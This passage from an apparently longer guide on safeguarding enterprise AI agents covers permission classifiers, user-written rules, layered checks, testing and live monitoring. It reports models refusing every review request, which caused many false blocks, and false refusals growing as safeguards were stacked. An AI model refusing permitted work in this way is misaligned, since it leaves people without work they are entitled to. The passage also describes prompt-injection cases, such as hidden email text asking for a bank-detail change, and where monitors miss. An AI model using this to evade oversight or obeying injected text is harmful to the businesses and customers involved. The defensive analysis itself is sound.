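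A November 2026 follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found another reason for the high miss rate. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose classifiers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, although the request didn't mention ownership. The user might have caught this mistake, but the classifier had no access to the rule.

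The researchers then added the missing limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular person and project. They reran the classifiers on the same actions, with and without these limits.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
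|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Clearer limits reduced both kinds of error, which changing a threshold can't do. They also improved the agents' own choices. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The exact miss rates for Claude Code are uncertain because they are based on 24 forbidden actions. Without the added limits, its classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 on three occasions.

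Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused every request to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of tasks, the same refusals raised the number of blocked permitted actions from 23 to 134 out of 224.

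Access to tool results helped the classifier only once the limits were clear, when it cut the average miss rate across ten model settings from 9% to 2%. It helped most with commands that named a job only by its number, because the classifier needed the earlier results to find out who owned the job. Giving the classifier raw tool results would expose it to injections, but ordinary software can supply the relevant facts instead. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, Claude Code now checks for such changes and shows the classifier the result.

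Some misses remained even when the classifier identified the limits correctly. Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A company should therefore specify that low risk doesn't make up for missing permission.

The added limits were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Limits written by a company might not be, but the company assistant can still supply some limits automatically. When an employee starts a refund from a support ticket, the application can attach a statement that the task covers only that customer's orders and the items named in the ticket. It can also look up who placed the order and pass that to the classifier as a separate field.

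### Rules that users write themselves

Users can state such limits in standing rules, but the rules they write often leave the decision open. In a study of 113 people who don't work in software, Yan compared three ways of controlling an agent. One group, the 34 people described earlier, approved or rejected each of 18 actions in a simulated day. The other two groups supervised the same actions. In one of them, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Unlike auto mode, this model never blocked an action itself.

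The third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories, such as spending money or reading private information.

| | User approves each action | Model passes some, user decides the rest | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
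| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated review wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over a single day.

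The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask" rules. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study doesn't explain why people with rules approved more when asked. They may have assumed that their rules had already removed the dangerous actions.

The categories were also too broad for a simple yes or no. Booking the requested airport ride and buying an unrequested lounge pass both counted as spending money, so "never" would have blocked useful work. But their breadth wasn't the whole problem, because 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for the private-information category even though every action in it went too far.

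The later recruits all joined the rules group instead of being assigned at random, which weakens the comparison. When Yan analysed only the people recruited before that change, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was slightly larger, at 25 points. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so the company shouldn't take employees' confidence as evidence that its rules work.

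Experienced users can write standing rules that allow too much. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program written in a common language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests.

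Rules can also fail because of how software applies them. In a separate test, Yan used a model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. Based on those categories, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Rules that match the text of a command can also fail when the agent writes the command differently. For example, Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning "git push" doesn't cover the same operation with an extra option between the two words.

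The company can avoid both problems because it has few tools and knows what each one does. Its developers can label the tools by hand and write rules about specific fields, such as the refund amount and the destination account. Employees could still add narrow rules, such as one that lets the assistant send order confirmations to a customer's registered address without asking.

### Current defaults for businesses

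A business that uses Claude Code may now have automated review without having chosen it. When Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, Enterprise customers still had to opt in. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the same version number.

Manual mode is the default for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and for automated runs without a user present. In those automated runs, any action that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. An organisation whose policy requires human approval of every command should check these settings.

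Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them. This could worsen the problem of vague consent. A company that wants its agent to ask which branch or customer a user means should say so in the agent's instructions and test whether it asks.

### Choosing between rules, automated review and prompts

A standing rule suits a decision that should always come out the same way, such as refusing to refund more than the customer paid. Ordinary software should apply the rule before any model reviews the action, as Claude Code does with its blocking rules. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation is less dependable, because Claude Code can lose it when shortening a long conversation.

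Automated review suits tasks with too many steps for anyone to check, if most mistakes are reversible and the limits of the task are clear. Suppose, as before, that 1% of disclosures of customer data are mistakes and each mistake costs 10,000. A classifier that caught 83% of them would save 83 per disclosure. One that caught 19%, as in the stress test, would save 19, only 2 more than an employee who catches 17%. Neither test measured this kind of mistake in a similar company, so the company would have to measure its own catch rate before removing the prompt.

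A prompt is still useful when only the user knows what they meant and they see few enough prompts to read each one. For the company assistant, the choices might look like this:

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund more than the customer paid | Standing rule that blocks it | No employee should be able to approve it |
| Draft replies, update tickets and queue small refunds for 30 claims | Automated review, with the limits of the task attached | There are many steps, and most are easy to reverse |
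| Refund more than $50 on an order with several items | Confirmation prompt | The employee knows which item they meant |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Finance employee who calls the supplier | A single miss could be very expensive |

Anthropic gives similar advice for its own product and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

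## Testing the combined safeguards and monitoring them in use

The company now has to arrange its checks and test how well they work together. Microsoft's guardrail service can check the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The company's assistant needs all four checks, because an attack can arrive in a document and do damage through a tool without appearing in the user's message.

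### The complete request flow

1. Ordinary software identifies the user and looks up their role and permissions.
2. The classifier cascade scores the request, and the score determines whether it passes, goes to review or stops.
3. The application fetches any records and documents, and another classifier scans them for hidden instructions before the main model reads them.
4. If a detail is missing and the records don't supply it, the assistant asks the user.
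5. When the model proposes a tool call, software applies the standing rules. Depending on the action, the call then runs or goes to automated review, a confirmation prompt or a second employee.
6. The tool runs exactly the call that passed these checks, and an output check reads the reply before the user does.

The clarifying question has to come before the confirmation prompt, since an approval covers only one exact call.

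Suppose a customer with one open order asks when it will arrive. The classifier passes the question, the software confirms that the order belongs to this customer, and the assistant gives the delivery date without asking the customer to clarify or approve anything.

Another customer has three recent orders and types "refund my order". The classifier passes this too, because the text is harmless. The assistant lists the orders, and the customer picks a $180 desk that never arrived. The refund tool checks that the customer paid at least $180. If the courier's record also shows no delivery, the customer confirms the amount and the card. If the record shows a delivery, the claim goes to the fraud specialist.

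Finally, an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email that contains hidden text telling the assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The scan in step 3 should catch this. If it doesn't, the model may propose the change, but the standing rule sends every such change to a finance employee who calls the supplier on a known number. The employee still gets the summary, and the output check looks for links or instructions that the hidden text may have added to it.

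### What the layers add up to

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that security advice often recommends layers without calculating how much protection each one adds. The usual calculation multiplies the miss rates. If 1,000 injections would each lead to an action needing the user's confirmation, a classifier that stops 90% leaves 100. If users stop 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 get through. If tired users stop 5%, 95 get through. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates come from different settings, and they don't apply when the attacker is the user.

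Multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently. If the injections that fool the classifier are also the most convincing ones to a person, users might stop none of the remaining 100. For two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the same inputs, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Independence means that *ρ* is zero.

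Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these joint misses on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.43. Pairing one of those judges with a set of fixed rules, which missed 13.4% on their own, worked much better. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence, although that result rests on only seven actions and doesn't prove independence.

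Yang also expresses the joint miss rate *P* as an equivalent number of independent layers, *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges *n* is 1.32, so the second adds about a third of an independent layer. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises against using a model to guard itself. Yang's results suggest that switching to another vendor's model helps little and a different kind of check helps more.

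A layer's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Nobody tuned attacks to these checks, so the joint miss rates could be much higher against a determined attacker.

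The results also depend on how testers count requests sent to review. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every action sent to review counted as caught, and 9.8% if none did. If reviewers caught 80% of the dangerous actions sent to them, the miss rate would be about 3.1%.

Even joint miss rates can mislead when one layer changes the next layer's input. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older small model, and attacked them separately and together. Without the strongest safeguard, a guard model, the separate results implied that 47% of harmful tasks would get through the other six, but 57% got through when those six were used together.

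False refusals grew even more. When the researchers ran each safeguard alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled system refused 83. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or the way the model answers it, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither produced alone. The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards cut successful attacks only to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals because the harmless prompts in this test resembled harmful ones, but the company clearly has to test the assembled system.

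### A test procedure

The company should first choose its thresholds on one set of labelled requests, then freeze them along with the model versions, prompts and rules. If testers adjust a threshold after seeing the results, they need new test cases. They can then run five tests on the frozen system:

| Test | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests from later live traffic | How often the system blocks, questions or delays honest users | How many attacks it misses |
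| Newly written attacks | Catch rate on unfamiliar attacks | What happens when an attacker adapts and retries |
| Attacks tuned to the whole system | How many attempts a break-in takes | Whether a better attacker would need fewer |
| Borderline pairs | Whether the system uses the evidence that separates honest from hostile users | How common such cases are |
| Planted cases for reviewers and users | Catch rates at the current workload | Catch rates for attacks unlike the planted ones |

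The harmless requests should come from real traffic that nobody used to build the classifier. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns that precision and recall measured on deliberately difficult cases do not estimate performance in production. The sample also has to be large. If the system flags 10 of 1,000 harmless requests, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 flags in 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

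New attacks are important in testing because a guard may have been trained on the public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts often presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may just have been harder. Either way, a buyer relying on the public score would have overestimated how well the guard handled the new prompts. Detection also varies with the type of attack. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of injections aimed at agents, with about the same share of false alarms.

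A tuned attack succeeds only if it gets a harmful action past every layer. Testers should report the number of attempts, the number of successes and the time spent. If 100 separate attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

The two requests in a borderline pair have the same wording and differ only in the user's intent, as when two employees ask for last month's bank transfers for different reasons. The test should therefore include whatever else the real system could check, such as the employee's role, records and answer to a clarifying question. As in AgentAbstain, the system should get credit only if it handles both requests correctly. If the records and answers are also identical, no check can tell the requests apart, and the company has to limit what either employee can obtain.

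The planted cases for reviewers and users should appear at a realistic rate, because people who expect many attacks read more carefully than usual.

### Comparisons of commercial platforms

A company that buys its classifier can start from published comparisons. In April 2026, Li, Li and colleagues tested four products on 1,018 inputs from public collections of attacks (*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*). Human annotators judged 852 of the inputs harmful and the other 166 harmless.

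| Product | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Lakera Guard | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| DKnownAI Guard | 3.5% | 9.6% |

The researchers work for the company that sells DKnownAI Guard, which came first on both measures. It beat AWS on harmless inputs by only one input. Li and colleagues also applied different thresholds, counting any Azure content warning above the lowest severity as a block but a Lakera warning only if its confidence was high. The harmless inputs were all borderline cases, so these rates can't be used to predict how many ordinary customers each product would block.

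An older comparison, Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, did include ordinary requests. It covers three unnamed cloud platforms as they stood before March 2025, at their strictest settings. Their input filters blocked 53%, 91% and 92% of 123 jailbreaks, and 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts. The third platform blocked only two more jailbreaks than the second but 125 more harmless prompts, most of them maths questions. The products have probably changed since then, but a buyer should still test with both attacks and everyday requests.

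### Testing near the refusal boundary

A fixed test can become too easy to reveal a change. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, published a method in May 2026 that looks for prompts a model handles correctly about half the time. It uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of passing an item is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *β* the item's difficulty. If *θ* falls by 0.5, the pass rate drops from 50% to 38% on a boundary item, but only from 99% to 98.4% on an easy one.

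The researchers built separate scales for four abilities, including refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful. They ran each item 40 times on nine open models to estimate its difficulty. A new model first takes a selection of these items. If its ability lies outside the range of the nine models, a search program writes new items by combining plain requests with complications such as role-play. The program scores each item as 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the chance that the model passes it, so it favours items that the model passes half the time.

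One new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an ability of 3.60 at refusing harmful requests and −2.20 at answering harmless ones. On items an average reference model would pass half the time, Falcon-H1R-7B would refuse 97% of the harmful requests but answer only 10% of the harmless ones. A test of harmful requests alone would have ranked it best of the five new models.

Wang and colleagues' method gives less certain estimates outside the reference range. A shortened version of the test put Falcon's refusal ability at 4.91, while the full test with new boundary items put it at 3.28. The method also relies on language models to write and judge many of the items, and it tests a model without its surrounding safeguards. Because boundary items aren't the strongest attacks, the method can't replace testing with attacks tuned to the system.

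The company can use the idea by collecting requests that its own system treats inconsistently and rerunning them after every update. It also needs to fix the inconsistent handling of harmful requests, because a user could get one through by trying again.

### Monitoring live traffic

The company should run a new check silently before letting it block anyone. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that reports violations without acting on them, and Microsoft has a similar "annotate" mode for some of its filters. Staff can label a sample of the requests the check would have blocked, along with some it would have passed, then adjust the threshold. The existing safeguards have to stay on during this period. Staff can't learn from a silent run how people will react to a block, such as by rewording the request or giving up.

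Once the check is live, its performance can drift because the traffic changes or because the system does. The company can distinguish the two by rerunning a fixed set of requests every day. The traffic has probably changed if the share of live requests flagged rises while results on the fixed set hold steady, whereas a shift in the fixed-set results probably means that something in the system has changed. Yang requested one Claude Opus version and received another in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the version name recorded with each call. The application should therefore log the model version for every call.

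Staff also need to keep labelling samples of passed requests, because flag counts leave out the attacks that get through.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions. The report, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

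Appeals from blocked users help to find false positives, but they give an incomplete count. Suppose the system blocks 200 requests in a day, 20 users appeal and reviewers overturn 15 of the blocks. At least 15 blocks were wrong, but the 180 requests that nobody appealed may have come from attackers or from honest users who gave up. Reviewers should check a sample of those requests too.

Averages can hide overloaded users. If 1,000 employees see 2,000 confirmation prompts a day, the average is two, but 20 claims handlers might each be seeing 60, enough to cause approval fatigue. The company should count prompts and clarifying questions for each user, and record how often an answer changes what the assistant does.

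Delay needs a similar breakdown, because the typical response time doesn't show the few requests that wait hours for review. Writer, which sells software for building AI applications, offers a check that runs alongside the main model and holds the response until both finish. If the check takes 0.1 seconds and the model takes 1.5, the user waits 1.5 seconds instead of 1.6. A company using this check would pay for some answers it throws away, and it would have to hold tool calls until the check finishes. Time-outs need to be counted separately. MuleSoft's connector for Amazon's guardrails rejects a request by default if the check takes more than five seconds, but an administrator can set it to let the request through unchecked.

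If the company handles 2,000 reviews a day at a cost of 5 each, 5,000 clarifying questions at 0.5 and 2,000 confirmation prompts at 0.5, the daily total is 13,500, or 0.135 for each of its 100,000 requests, excluding the cost of computing. Reviews make up about three-quarters of the total, so choosing cases for review more accurately would save the most.

The company should decide in advance which changes require action. It might start with these triggers and adjust them after a few months:

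| Signal | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests flagged | Outside the normal range for that weekday, two days running | Rerun the fixed set and label a new sample |
| Model version | Any change | Repeat the automated tests before relying on the new version |
| Appeals | Ten overturned blocks in a week for the same reason | Correct the category or threshold |
| Reviewers' planted cases | Catch rate below 70% | Check their workload and the evidence they see |
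| Confirmation prompts | More than 20 a day for one user | Remove low-value prompts or make the actions reversible |
| Time-outs | More than 1 in 1,000 requests | Add capacity and check that risky actions were held |
| Confirmed loss | Any attack that passed every layer | Find what each layer missed and test variations of the attack |

After any retuning, the company should test the whole system again, because a change to one check affects what reaches the others. It also needs to keep adding test cases. Otherwise, staff will gradually tune the system to the existing ones, and the test scores will improve even if the protection doesn't.
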